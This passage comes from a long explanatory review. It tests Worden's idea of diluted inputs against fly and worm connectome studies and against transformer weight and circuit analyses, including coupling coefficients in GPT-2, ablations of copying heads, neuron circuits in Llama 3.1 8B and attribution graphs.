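This puts the simple two-part loop in doubt. Turner-Evans and colleagues had already found that strong light on the compass neurons reliably excited the shift neurons, while weaker light sometimes excited them, sometimes inhibited them and sometimes had no effect. The step from compass to shift neurons may therefore be partly indirect. Later connectome work changed the diagram again. *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* (2024) points out that compass neurons also excite one another directly, which probably helps the bump of activity persist, and that a return connection used in several earlier models is very weak.

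So researchers kept revising the circuit's diagram without changing the function they attributed to it. A successful stimulation experiment shows that the stimulated cells matter, but not that the signal takes the route in the diagram.

The sparse result does not contradict Worden either. Franconville and colleagues warn that their method could miss weak connections, and that these may dominate the bridge. They also used the overlap of branches as their benchmark, so they did not test whether synapse counts predict response strength.

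### Eight neurons and the escape reflex

The escape neurons in Minnick and colleagues' simulation are the giant fibres, a pair that runs from the brain to the nerve cord. *The Drosophila connectome reveals axo-axonic synapses on descending neurons* (Ceballos, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports 97 neurons in a nerve cord connectome that synapse directly onto the giant fibres' axons, the long output branches. Eight of these belong to one type, AN08B098, which carries signals up from the nerve cord and sends an unusually large share of its output to the giant fibres.

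The researchers stimulated the giant fibres electrically in five flies, just below the strength needed to make them fire reliably. The jump and flight muscles responded about 20% of the time. When light activated the AN08B098 neurons as well, the muscles responded nearly every time. The effect did not appear in flies without a working light-sensitive protein. The genetic line also labels a few neurons of another type, but these connect only weakly to the giant fibres.

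Eight neurons out of 97 can therefore have a large effect when they act together on a cell that is already close to firing. The researchers activated these neurons but did not silence them in living flies, so the experiment doesn't show that the fly needs them to escape. Activating the eight also made a giant fibre fire more often in a simulation of the whole nerve cord in which every neuron received random background input. Deleting other neurons that might have relayed their signal made no significant difference.

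The position of these synapses may matter as much as their number. Light could still make the giant fibres fire after the researchers removed the fly's head, so spikes can start in the nerve cord as well as in the brain. Ceballos and colleagues think that the AN08B098 neurons act on the site in the nerve cord where spikes start. A dilution factor gives every synapse equal weight, wherever it is on the cell.

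### What counts as one input?

In most of these experiments, the researchers manipulated a group of neurons, whereas Worden's dilution factor describes a single neuron. The giant fibres come closest to an exception, since activating that one pair is enough to drive the jump muscle.

Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, calculates shares for cell types instead of individual neurons. He defines the strength of a connection from cell type A to cell type B as the fraction of B's input synapses that come from A, then multiplies these fractions along a two-step path. The fraction corresponds to Worden's dilution factor, and the product to his dilution product. Seung used this method to predict that three types of neuron in the fly's visual system, called Dm3, respond to the orientation of lines, though nobody had yet recorded from them.

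The main input to Dm3 comes from Tm1 cells. There is one Tm1 cell for each hexagonal pixel of the fly's eye, and each does the same job for its own point in space. Worden's test for parallel neurons would not detect this, because it identifies pairs by their shared partners. Two Tm1 cells that serve opposite edges of the eye share few or no targets, so they score close to zero. Many of the neurons that failed his test could still belong to a type whose members do the same thing in different places.

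Cells that do the same job do not necessarily combine their effects on the same target, though. A Tm1 cell at one edge of the eye does not strengthen the input to a Dm3 cell at the other edge. Seung shows a typical Dm3 cell that gets strong input from Tm1 cells in just three columns of the eye, arranged in a line. The useful unit for that Dm3 cell is those few Tm1 cells.

The same is true of the compass neurons. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* reports that their wiring pattern repeats consistently around the ring, so it is reasonable to draw them as one box. But if they were all active at once, there would be no bump of activity to represent the fly's heading. The neurons inside the bump carry the signal, and this set changes whenever the fly turns. The relevant share is therefore that of the set, rather than that of a single neuron or the whole type.

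Worden's objection therefore has less force against diagrams whose boxes stand for populations of neurons, but a "small circuit" in such a diagram can contain many neurons. The heading circuit, for example, has only a handful of main cell types but more than 400 neurons.

### Signals and states that the wiring does not show

The roundworm *C. elegans* allows a broader test, because its nervous system has only 302 neurons. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head with light while imaging the others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results differed from what anatomical models predicted. Experiments with mutant worms traced part of the difference to signalling outside synapses, including neuropeptides that acted in less than a second, often between neurons with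 no direct connection. The atlas also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomical models did.

A circuit diagram drawn from synapses can miss an important link if the signal is a chemical released at a distance. A dilution factor has the same problem, because it leaves that link out of a neuron's total input. If the chemical has a strong effect, even a neuron that supplies 40% of its target's input synapses may not control that target.

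The effect of a connection can also change from one moment to the next. In the dissected fly brains that Franconville and colleagues studied, baseline activity rose and fell spontaneously, and some excitatory responses depended on it. The researchers expect the brain's state to alter connections in the central complex, where many different neuromodulators act. They also found no input from the bridge to the one output cell type they identified, and suggest that these cells may respond only when a second region is active too. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* (2026) notes that in the intact fly, the bump that signals heading may follow only partly, jump or become unstable when what the fly sees does not match its own movement.

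Thresholds, neuromodulators and changing background activity can make different connections matter at different times without the internal messengers that Worden proposes. His multi-state neurons would also have this effect, but none of these experiments looked for the messengers.

### Circuits that are easy to study

Researchers chose these circuits partly because they are unusually clear. Turner-Evans and colleagues say they took advantage of the central complex's small size, orderly layout and well-described cell types. Ceballos and colleagues picked AN08B098 because it was the strongest group that targeted the giant fibres almost exclusively. The giant fibres are also unusual because 97 partners synapse onto their axons in the nerve cord, while a typical neuron running from the brain to the nerve cord has only one such partner.

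Researchers have not run such tests on much of the fly's brain. Anatomists have classified all of the roughly 40,000 neurons in each optic lobe, but even there, Seung notes, physiologists have recorded the visual responses of fewer than 20% of the more than 200 cell types unique to the lobe. The heading and escape circuits show that small groups of neurons can control their targets in a densely connected brain, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens.

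## Measuring the same statistics in a transformer's weights

Researchers have every weight in a transformer, so they do not have to infer connection strengths from images. They can measure Worden's two statistics, loops and dilution, across the whole network instead of starting from a circuit that happens to be easy to study.

### Paths instead of loops

In a forward pass, the model processes a text once to predict the next token. Information only moves from earlier layers to later ones, so a signal never returns to a unit it has already passed through. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) list a model's attention heads in layer order and put the strengths of their links in a matrix. All the non-zero entries lie on one side of the diagonal, which makes every eigenvalue zero. Activity therefore cannot sustain itself within a pass the way the fly's heading bump does.

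Loops arise only when the model generates text. Each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a head can affect its own later input by changing which token the model produces. Internal results from earlier tokens also feed into the processing of later ones, but only from a lower layer to a higher one. Worden's argument about diluted loops therefore has no direct counterpart inside a forward pass.

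The nearest equivalent in a transformer is the number of paths a signal can take. Elhage and colleagues showed that multiplying out the layers of an attention-only transformer gives its output as a sum of terms, one for each path from input to output. With 12 layers of 12 heads, as in GPT-2 small, a path can go through any one head in each layer or skip the layer. That gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths for a given set of attention patterns. MLP neurons add vastly more paths. Counting only chains of three neurons in successively later layers, GPT-2 small has 6.4 trillion, and the average neuron is on about 520 million of them, compared with 300 3-cycles in Worden's count for the fly.

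Every unit can in principle read from every earlier one, so we learn little from counting paths until we know how strong the links are.

### The coupling coefficient

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures the strength of every possible link in seven models. (This is Richard Zhe Wang, not the Wang who led the study of the indirect object circuit.) Each component writes to the residual stream through a matrix W and reads from it through a matrix R. The coupling coefficient between a writer and a later reader is

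C = ‖RW‖ ÷ (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The product RW describes what happens when one component writes and the other reads. Dividing by the sizes of the two matrices leaves a score from 0 to 1 for how well they line up. Elhage and colleagues had used the same score on a few pairs of heads in small models.

For two MLP neurons in GPT-2, C is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the first neuron's write direction and the second's read direction. A score of 0.5 means an angle of 60° or 120°, and at 120° the first neuron inhibits the second. For heads, which read and write along many directions, C² is a weighted average of the squared cosines between the write and read directions.

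Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so in d dimensions they average 1/d. The mean of C² for a random pair of directions is also 1/d, and Wang proves that the same chance level applies to heads. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so the mean of C² is 0.0013, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.036.

### Many more strong links than chance predicts

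GPT-2 small has 622,854,144 pairs of neurons in which one could send information to the other. If the neurons' directions were random, the strongest of these links would typically have a cosine of about 0.22. In the trained model, the strongest has a cosine of 0.89.

| Cosine of at least | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs in GPT-2 small | Average per reading neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 18,000 | 511,605 | 15 |
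| 0.2 | 14 | 140,927 | 4.2 |
| 0.3 | 10⁻⁸ | 26,100 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 2,066 | 0.06 |

Training has clearly created these links. On ordinary text, the activities of neuron pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 have a median correlation of 0.31 (again ignoring the sign), compared with 0.03 for random pairs. But only about one pair in 4,400 has a cosine of at least 0.2, and the spread of the other cosines is within 3% of what chance predicts. GPT-2 small also has more links of at least 0.5 than similar models with the same number of neuron pairs, such as Pythia-160m (725 links) and GPT-Neo-125M (376).

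Heads are much less random. An earlier head can affect a later one through the later head's queries and keys, which determine where it attends, or through its values, which determine what it passes on. In GPT-2 small, 55% of the links through keys are well above chance and 34% are well below it. For links through values, the figures are 25% and 65%. In an untrained model of the same shape, 2% fall on either side.

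A link below chance means that the later head reads almost nothing of what the earlier one writes. This avoidance affects dilution by removing some of the background that a head would otherwise receive. Wang examined copies of Pythia-160m saved at different stages of training. Strong links through queries and keys appeared within the first 1,000 steps, while most of the avoidance developed later and increased until the end of training.

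### A dilution factor for GPT-2

Wang does not calculate dilution factors, but the published counts are enough for a rough estimate. It assumes that every neuron writes with equal strength, and that their activities vary equally and independently. An average reading neuron has 18,432 neurons upstream of it. The expected sum of their squared couplings by chance is

18,432 × 1/768 = 24

A link with a cosine of 0.5 adds 0.5² = 0.25, or about 1% of the total. In Worden's fly data, the median connection supplies 0.7% of a neuron's input, and the mean is 1.8%.

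The estimate depends on the receiving neuron's layer. Each layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so each earlier layer adds about 4 to the sum. A link of 0.5 supplies about 6% of the input to a neuron in the second layer, but only 0.6% in the twelfth. Dilution is greater in deeper models such as Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers. Its average sum is 64, so the same link supplies 0.4%.

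The similarity to the fly is somewhat misleading, because 0.7% is typical for a fly connection, while fewer than one in 300,000 neuron pairs in GPT-2 small reach a cosine of 0.5. An ordinary upstream neuron supplies about 0.005% of the total. The average downstream neuron has about four inputs with a cosine above 0.2, but together they supply only 1 to 2% of the total. Even a neuron with one input at a cosine of 0.5 would have an effective input count of about 3,800.

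Squaring the couplings gives each input's share of the variation in the reader's total input. Worden's dilution factor instead uses unsquared synapse counts. If we add up the cosines without squaring them, a link of 0.5 supplies only about 0.1% of the total, because the thousands of tiny cosines then make up more of it.

One could also count only cosines of at least 0.2 as links, but this would discard at least 98% of the total squared coupling, and the weak links are still in the model. The argument for this cutoff is that the tiny cosines are not connections, like pairs of fly neurons with no synapses or too few to pass the connectome's threshold. With this cutoff, the average reader has four inputs, and each supplies a substantial share. If these links were spread evenly through the network, the average neuron would be on about 27 chains of three neurons instead of 520 million.

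Judging by the weights alone, a single neuron's influence seems heavily diluted, more so than in the fly. But this could change a great deal depending on which neurons are active. If only 5% of the upstream neurons are active on a certain kind of text, and the strongly linked one is among them, the others add about 1.2 to the sum instead of 24, and the strong link supplies 17% of the total.

The correlations also suggest that the assumption of independence is wrong. A correlation of 0.31 means that one neuron's activity accounts for about 10% of the variation in the other's, ten times the estimated share of a link at 0.5. Some of this must come from other neurons that are active at the same time, since two neurons that respond to the same words will be correlated even if neither drives the other.

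### Thirty heads that copy text

GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, so Wang could map the links between them in more detail. With three kinds of link per pair, there are 28,512 candidates. Nearly half are significantly stronger than chance, too many for a clear diagram, so Wang compared each link with others of the same kind that span the same number of layers and kept the 1,051 that stood out. On average, a head has strong links from between five and six of the 72 heads upstream of it.

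A standard clustering method, using only the weights and no information about what any head does, divided the heads into five groups, each spanning at least eight layers. One group of 30 heads contained all five of the model's induction heads, the best-known type, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. That group also contained two of the three name movers from the indirect object circuit.

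To test whether this group is responsible for copying, Wang gave the model a sequence of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The model cannot predict the first sequence but can predict the repeat by copying, so the difference in prediction error between the two measures its copying ability. Wang then froze the output of each selected head at its average.

| Heads frozen in GPT-2 small | Number | Copying ability lost |
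|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| Head that attends to the previous token | 1 | 1.9% |
| Rest of the group | 24 | 13.5% |
| Whole group except the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% |
| Random heads from the same layers (median) | 30 | 1.9% |

The five induction heads are an important part of the mechanism, but not all of it. Freezing the previous-token head alone had almost no effect, and freezing the 24 other heads had little, but freezing all 25 together removed nearly three quarters of the ability. The heads must partly substitute for one another, which testing them one at a time would not reveal.

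In some larger models, the five heads that look most like induction heads hardly matter on their own:

| Model | Heads in group | Lost without five induction heads | Lost without whole group | Lost without random heads outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
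| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

A loss above 100% means the model predicted the repeat worse than the original. In a sixth model, GPT-Neo-125M, freezing random heads did so much damage that the test was uninformative.

These results support the idea that strong weights can identify units that work together, but they give less support to a small dominant circuit. The group in GPT-2 small contains a fifth of the model's heads, and the one in Pythia-2.8B contains 43%. Wang did not test whether the 30 heads could copy text with everything else frozen, or what the other four groups do.

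### Many neurons, few directions

Wang repeated the test with the neurons that write most strongly to GPT-2 small's five induction heads. Freezing the top 100 removed 0.6% of the copying ability. Freezing the top 1,000, which is 2.7% of all neurons, removed 19.5%, while freezing 1,000 random neurons from the same layers removed 0.1%. Wang describes this support as "real but diffuse". Worden's point about single inputs therefore seems to hold here. No small set of neurons has much effect, but the weights can be used to find a large set that does.

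Copying is a hard test for neurons, because induction heads get their input mainly from other heads. Four of the five induction heads are each among the three heads in their layer with the weakest links from neurons. Wang suggests that recalling facts, which depends more on MLPs, would be a fairer test.

Many units can also act through the same direction in the residual stream, but an input count includes each one separately. Wang pooled the couplings of all the heads to find the directions they use most, then chose the two that carry the most information about a token's position compared with information about its identity. Removing those two directions from GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream reduced its copying ability by 92.3%, compared with 0.2% for two random directions.

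This intervention is not very selective. It increased the model's prediction error on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, about three times as much as freezing the group of 30 heads did. In Pythia-6.9B the increase was 8.6 nats, which is severe damage. Still, the result shows that a behaviour can depend on a very small part of the stream even when many units use that part and each matters little on its own.

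### Do strongly linked heads work at the same time?

Li and colleagues used methods from brain imaging to compare wiring with activity. They used the weights to measure how strongly heads are linked, with a score similar to Wang's but without dividing by the size of the matrices. They then ran each model on a large sample of text, recorded the size of every head's output at each token, and calculated which heads tended to be active together. Heads in a layer all read the same residual stream, so they corrected for its overall size.

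The researchers first grouped GPT-2 small's heads only by their activity on ordinary text, then compared the groups with the seven roles in the 26-head indirect object circuit. The agreement was 0.37 to 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. An untrained network scored 0.05, but a fairer baseline is 0.17, which the same groups scored when the researchers shuffled the role labels. Activity on ordinary text therefore contains some information about the heads' roles, but far too little to reconstruct the circuit.

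The relationship between heads' link strength and their co-activity was weaker. The correlation would be close to 1 if strongly linked heads were usually active together.

| Model | All layers | Strongest part | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −0.03 | 0.20 (middle and late) | 0.20 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.00 | 0.40 (early) | −0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.075 | 0.17 (early) | 0.01 |

Across a whole model, link strength barely predicts which heads are active together. This is consistent with Wang's result for neurons, which compares the strongest few thousand pairs with random ones. The strongest pairs can differ from random pairs even when the correlation over all pairs is close to zero.

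The size of a head's output is also a crude measure. A head that copies names might produce equally large outputs whether it copies "Mary" or "John", so another head could depend on which name was copied without the two heads ever becoming active together. Li and colleagues present their method as a way to suggest circuits for researchers to test with interventions.

### The same link in the weights and on a prompt

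Other researchers have compared weights with what a model does on a particular text. Many of them use transcoders, trained substitutes for MLP layers that have a large number of features, of which only a few are active at once. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, write the contribution of one feature to a later one as

contribution = activity of the sending feature × fixed weight between the two features

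An input's share of the weight is the same for every text, but its share of the signal changes with the activity. In a transformer, we can measure both.

The main example is a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B that responds to the word "all". On the prompt "The team completed all", its two largest inputs were the word "all" itself, which contributed 8.91, and a feature in layer 18, which contributed 8.03. The link from layer 18 could be correctly identified from the weights. But the words with the largest weights were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which have no obvious relation to "all" and do not activate the feature.

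On the same prompt, one input clearly dominated the layer 18 feature, which received 60.67 from the word "all" and only 8.39 from its next largest input. In this case, the weights also indicated the right word.

Other strong weights did not show what activates a feature. One of the strongest links into a feature that responds to insect larvae comes from a feature about questions and FAQ pages. A feature that responds to words like "plots" links strongly to one for Python plotting code, which makes sense, but the word "plots" alone does not activate the code feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues therefore ran every candidate word through the model and kept only those that activated the feature in question. They could describe 59% of features in GPT-2 small this way, but only 33% in Gemma-2-2B and 25% in Llama-3.2-1B. Many of the remaining features depend on context.

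### Large weights that do nothing

The usual explanation for a strong link from FAQ pages to insect larvae is superposition, the storing of features in overlapping directions. When features overlap, a useful link between two of them also creates accidental links between others that lie in similar directions. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider these accidental links a central obstacle to describing a whole model from its weights. They studied attribution graphs, which trace a model's computation on one prompt at a time (*Circuit Tracing*), mainly to avoid this problem.

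*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* identifies specific accidental weights in a trained one-layer transformer. It calculates the fixed weights between all of the model's tokens, positions, features and outputs, which turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. The largest weight from the token "IN" to an output favours "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It does little harm because other parts of the model outweigh it.

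The researchers then estimated how much each weight affects the model's output and whether it improves predictions. Useful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so a link's function can't be inferred from the size of its weight. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect increased the prediction error by 0.01 nats, and removing 85% increased it by 0.1 nats.

This result helps anyone drawing small circuits, because most of the links counted in a dilution factor's total could be removed with little effect. However, the researchers found more useful weights than the original model had parameters. Removing interference made the network much sparser but left more than a handful of links per unit. The model is also tiny, and larger ones may differ.

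### What static weights leave out

Like a connectome, a transformer's weights don't include the activity that determines which links matter at a given moment. The coupling coefficient also leaves out how strongly a component writes, because it divides by the size of the component's matrix. A neuron whose write vector is perfectly aligned but very short scores 1, even though it may have almost no effect.

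Attention adds a complication that the fly's synapse counts do not have. In a given text, a head copies nothing from a token it does not attend to, even if the coupling is high.

GPT-2 also rescales the residual stream before passing it to each component, by an amount that depends on the text. This multiplies all of a unit's inputs by the same factor, so their shares stay the same. But the rescaling changes the strength of a path through several units at every step, so multiplying fixed couplings gives only a rough estimate of that strength.

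The neurons in many newer models do not fit the calculation so neatly. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain that models such as Llama, Gemma and OLMo use neurons with two read directions. In Llama and OLMo, the neuron's activity is

activity = Swish(gate input) × linear input

where Swish is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs. Each upstream neuron therefore has two cosines instead of one, and the two inputs multiply rather than add. If the gate input is strongly negative, the neuron stays nearly silent even when an upstream neuron supplies almost all of its linear input.

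## How many units and links a transformer's behaviour needs

A transformer's weights show which units could affect one another, but not how many of them a behaviour depends on. To find out, researchers run the model with as much of it ablated as possible and check whether the behaviour remains.

### How researchers search for a circuit

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, describes the usual workflow as choosing a behaviour, drawing the model as a graph, and pruning the graph. With the pruning spelled out, a typical search goes like this:

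1. Choose a behaviour, write prompts that produce it, and pick a score, such as the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers.
2. Decide what counts as a unit. It could be an attention head, a whole MLP layer, a single MLP neuron or a learned feature.
3. Estimate how much each unit or link contributes to the score, and rank them.
4. Keep the top ones and ablate the rest.
5. Measure faithfulness and completeness on new prompts, then repeat with more or fewer units.

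The first automated methods, around 2023, tested links one at a time, and later ones replaced most of these tests with quick estimates.

A quick way to estimate a unit's effect is to multiply the change in its activity between two prompts by the slope of the score with respect to that activity. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on an altered one, and each extra unit of activity raises the score by 0.2. The neuron's estimated effect is then 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. One backward pass through the model gives the slopes for every unit, so the method takes little compute. However, it estimates each unit's effect separately, so if two heads can stand in for each other, both may look unimportant.

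### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Arora and colleagues searched for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 MLP neurons in 32 layers. The model had to continue a sentence with a verb that agrees with its subject:

| What separates subject and verb | Start of sentence | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The parents | are |
| Nothing, but both are inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
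| A relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| A prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

Each sentence had a partner in which the subject changed from singular to plural or the reverse. For each of the four tasks, the researchers used 300 pairs to find a circuit and another 40 to test it. They measured the difference between the model's raw scores for the two verb forms.

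The researchers ranked neurons with RelP, which calculates the slopes in a simplified copy of the model. For each sentence, the copy freezes the attention patterns, the scaling of the residual stream and the curved part of each neuron's gate, so that nearly everything left is simple addition. But neurons in Llama still multiply two inputs together, which would count their contribution twice. If the inputs are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but multiplying each input by its slope credits each with 12. RelP therefore halves the slopes, so that each input gets 6. The researchers used the copy only for ranking and tested the circuits in the original model.

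About 200 neurons, or 0.04% of the model's total, gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four tasks. The number of distinct neurons may be smaller, because a neuron that matters at two words is counted twice. In a larger circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron in layer 19 appears at three words. The neurons that matter at the subject mostly encode whether a noun is plural. Those that matter at the last word are in much later layers and encode the form of the upcoming verb.

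The near-perfect completeness score is the stronger evidence against dilution. Without the circuit, the hundreds of thousands of other neurons were not enough to select the verb. But this test covers only MLP neurons and leaves the attention heads running. Wang and colleagues ablated attention heads in the indirect object circuit and left the MLPs intact, so neither test gives the size of a complete circuit.

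The count also depends heavily on the choice of unit. Earlier comparisons often used the 4,096 numbers that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, each of which mixes contributions from all 14,336 neurons in the layer. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activity before this mixing, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to develop distinct functions. With RelP, the neuron circuits were about as small as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a long list of features with only a few active at once. Checks on two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

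### A hundred links per neuron

The number of links is much larger. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, which can have up to about 500,000 links among them, and ranked each link from a neuron s to a later neuron t by

(share of t's activity that comes from s) × (t's contribution to the score)

The share in this formula is close to Worden's dilution factor, but it comes from activity on a particular sentence rather than from synapse counts. The researchers kept the strongest links and ablated the others. They needed about 100,000 links, or about 100 per neuron, to reach just over 80% faithfulness. Worden's fly neurons have 53 inputs on average.

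The paper describes these 100,000 links as 10% of the 500,000 candidates, but they are 20%. The 10% figure would be right if the total counted every pair of neurons in both directions. If the percentage is right and the number of links is wrong, the average is 50 links per neuron.

It is also unclear whether the behaviour needs so many links. Two hundred neurons can have at most 19,900 links among them, and ablating the other neurons leaves all of these intact. If 200 neurons restore the behaviour almost completely, 20,000 links should be enough, a fifth of the 100,000 that the link test required. The data may explain part of the difference, since the paper defines its link scores for sentences without an altered partner. Ranking links individually may also be a poor way to choose them, and a better search might need fewer.

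But even 19,900 links would be about 100 per neuron. A small number of neurons is enough for the behaviour, but as far as anyone has shown, each still has many inputs. A hundred inputs per neuron is a lot for a circuit diagram, though very few compared with the more than 200,000 neurons upstream of the average neuron in Llama. The count also doesn't measure how unequal the links are, and a few of the hundred could supply most of a neuron's activity.

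### From Dallas to Austin

A second experiment in the same paper used two-step questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 such questions for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and kept every neuron whose estimated contribution was at least 0.5% of the total score for the five most likely next tokens. They excluded 12 neurons by hand.

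This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. More than 200 neurons can pass the 0.5% threshold because a contribution that travels through several neurons counts for each of them. The researchers picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". An earlier Anthropic study found the same six groups in a different model, using learned features instead of neurons.

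The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activity by a chosen factor between −4 and 4 while the rest of the model ran normally. All of the six groups except "state" changed the model's top answer as expected. Suppressing the "Texas" group, which contains just two neurons, made the model name the capital of another state.

They also tested the most influential "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions, scaling its activity to between zero and twice its normal level. In most cases, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This neuron alone can therefore outweigh everything else that feeds into the answer, which Worden doubts a single input can do.

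These neurons were chosen because they looked important, so they are weak evidence about typical neurons. The 23 are a readable selection from the circuit, and the researchers did not show that they are sufficient on their own. Some of the descriptions are loose. One of the three "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un", and one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

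### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) builds circuits from learned features, on the view that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The method first trains a cross-layer transcoder to replace all of the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model".

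The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half the test prompts. The researchers had chosen fairly hard prompts, which the original model got right but with less than 80% confidence.

To study a particular prompt, researchers freeze the attention patterns and the scaling of the residual stream, then add an error term to each layer that corrects the transcoder's mistakes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the resulting model behaves identically to the original, but only on that prompt. The strength of a link between two features is the sending feature's activity multiplied by a weight that is fixed for the prompt, and the links into a feature add up exactly to its input. The attribution graph consists of the tokens, features,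 error terms and possible outputs, together with their links.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. To decide which to keep, the researchers ignore each link's sign and divide its size by the total input to the receiving unit. The resulting shares are again dilution factors, here measured from activity. The researchers then multiply the shares along every path to the output and add up the results, much as Bates and colleagues did for the fly's muscles and glands. Pruning the units and links with little influence typically leaves a tenth of the units and a five-hundredth of the links.

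A pruned graph still often has hundreds of units and tens of thousands of links. With 300 units and 30,000 links, for example, there would be 100 links per unit, as in Llama's neuron circuits. Smaller graphs explain less, as these versions of a graph for completing an acronym show:

| Units kept | Share of important inputs accounted for |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

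The first 27 units account for more than half of the inputs, and the next 209 add only half as much as those 27. A few units therefore matter far more than the rest, which are still too important to call noise.

The paper's "completeness" score in this table differs from the completeness defined earlier, and here higher is better. It measures how much of the input to influential units comes from features and tokens rather than from error terms or pruned units. A stricter "replacement score" counts only the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt rather than to an error term. An example graph for the 18-layer model scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement, so 39% of the influence on the output began in error terms, which nobody can interpret.

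Later transcoders have similar gaps. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (*Cross-Layer TopK*, 2026) trained one for the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B with 360 active features per token, and it left 27% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained. When they allowed ten active features in each layer, more than 40% went unexplained in layers 15 to 19. Letting the transcoder use more features in the middle layers lowered the error there by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

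Even without error terms, a graph might work differently from the model. *Circuit Tracing* reports that changing features in the graph and in the model had effects that pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers. Across pairs of features, the graph's estimate of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. The graphs are thus a good source of hypotheses, which researchers still have to test in the model.

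Freezing attention can also make an attribution graph look simpler than the computation it describes. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show how induction heads found it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends attribution graphs to Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes images as well as text, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph.

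### Circuits for a single question

Most circuits describe a task over many prompts. Explaining a particular answer requires a circuit for one prompt, which is harder to find inside the original model. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, tried this on the indirect object task with GPT-2 small. A circuit of 1,000 links recovered about 65% of the model's performance over the whole task, but a circuit of the same size for a single sentence recovered less than half on average. They attribute the gap to noisy gradients, which average out over many prompts, and to combined effects between links, which are missed when each link is scored separately.

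The usual faithfulness score also breaks down on single questions. On one multiple-choice question about marketing, the full model scored −0.04, the altered question −0.16, and a 5,000-link circuit 0.10. The standard formula gives a faithfulness of more than 2. Wu and Barez instead use

1 − |full model − circuit| ÷ |full model − altered question|

with a minimum of 0. This circuit scores 0, because it misses the full model's score by more than the whole gap between the original and altered questions.

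They then wrote nine paraphrases of each question, searched for a circuit with each version, and kept whichever of the ten circuits did best on the original. For questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, circuits with 5,000 of the 386,713 links in Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.6 on average. A search using only the original question needed about 200,000 links to match that score. A circuit may therefore look large only because the search missed a smaller one.

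If the best of ten circuits is chosen using the same question it is meant to explain, the choice favours lucky matches, because only one number has to agree. The search does find some real structure. In one example from the indirect object task, 66 of 500 links appeared in every version of the circuit, far more than chance would produce. But a high score does not mean that a circuit's features control the answer. In 32 prompts where GPT-2 small strongly favoured "he" or "she", the probabilities of the two words differed by 0.542 on average. Removing the gender features found in the best circuits reduced this difference by 0.063, and removing those found in the worst circuits reduced it by 0.011.

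### Links between larger units

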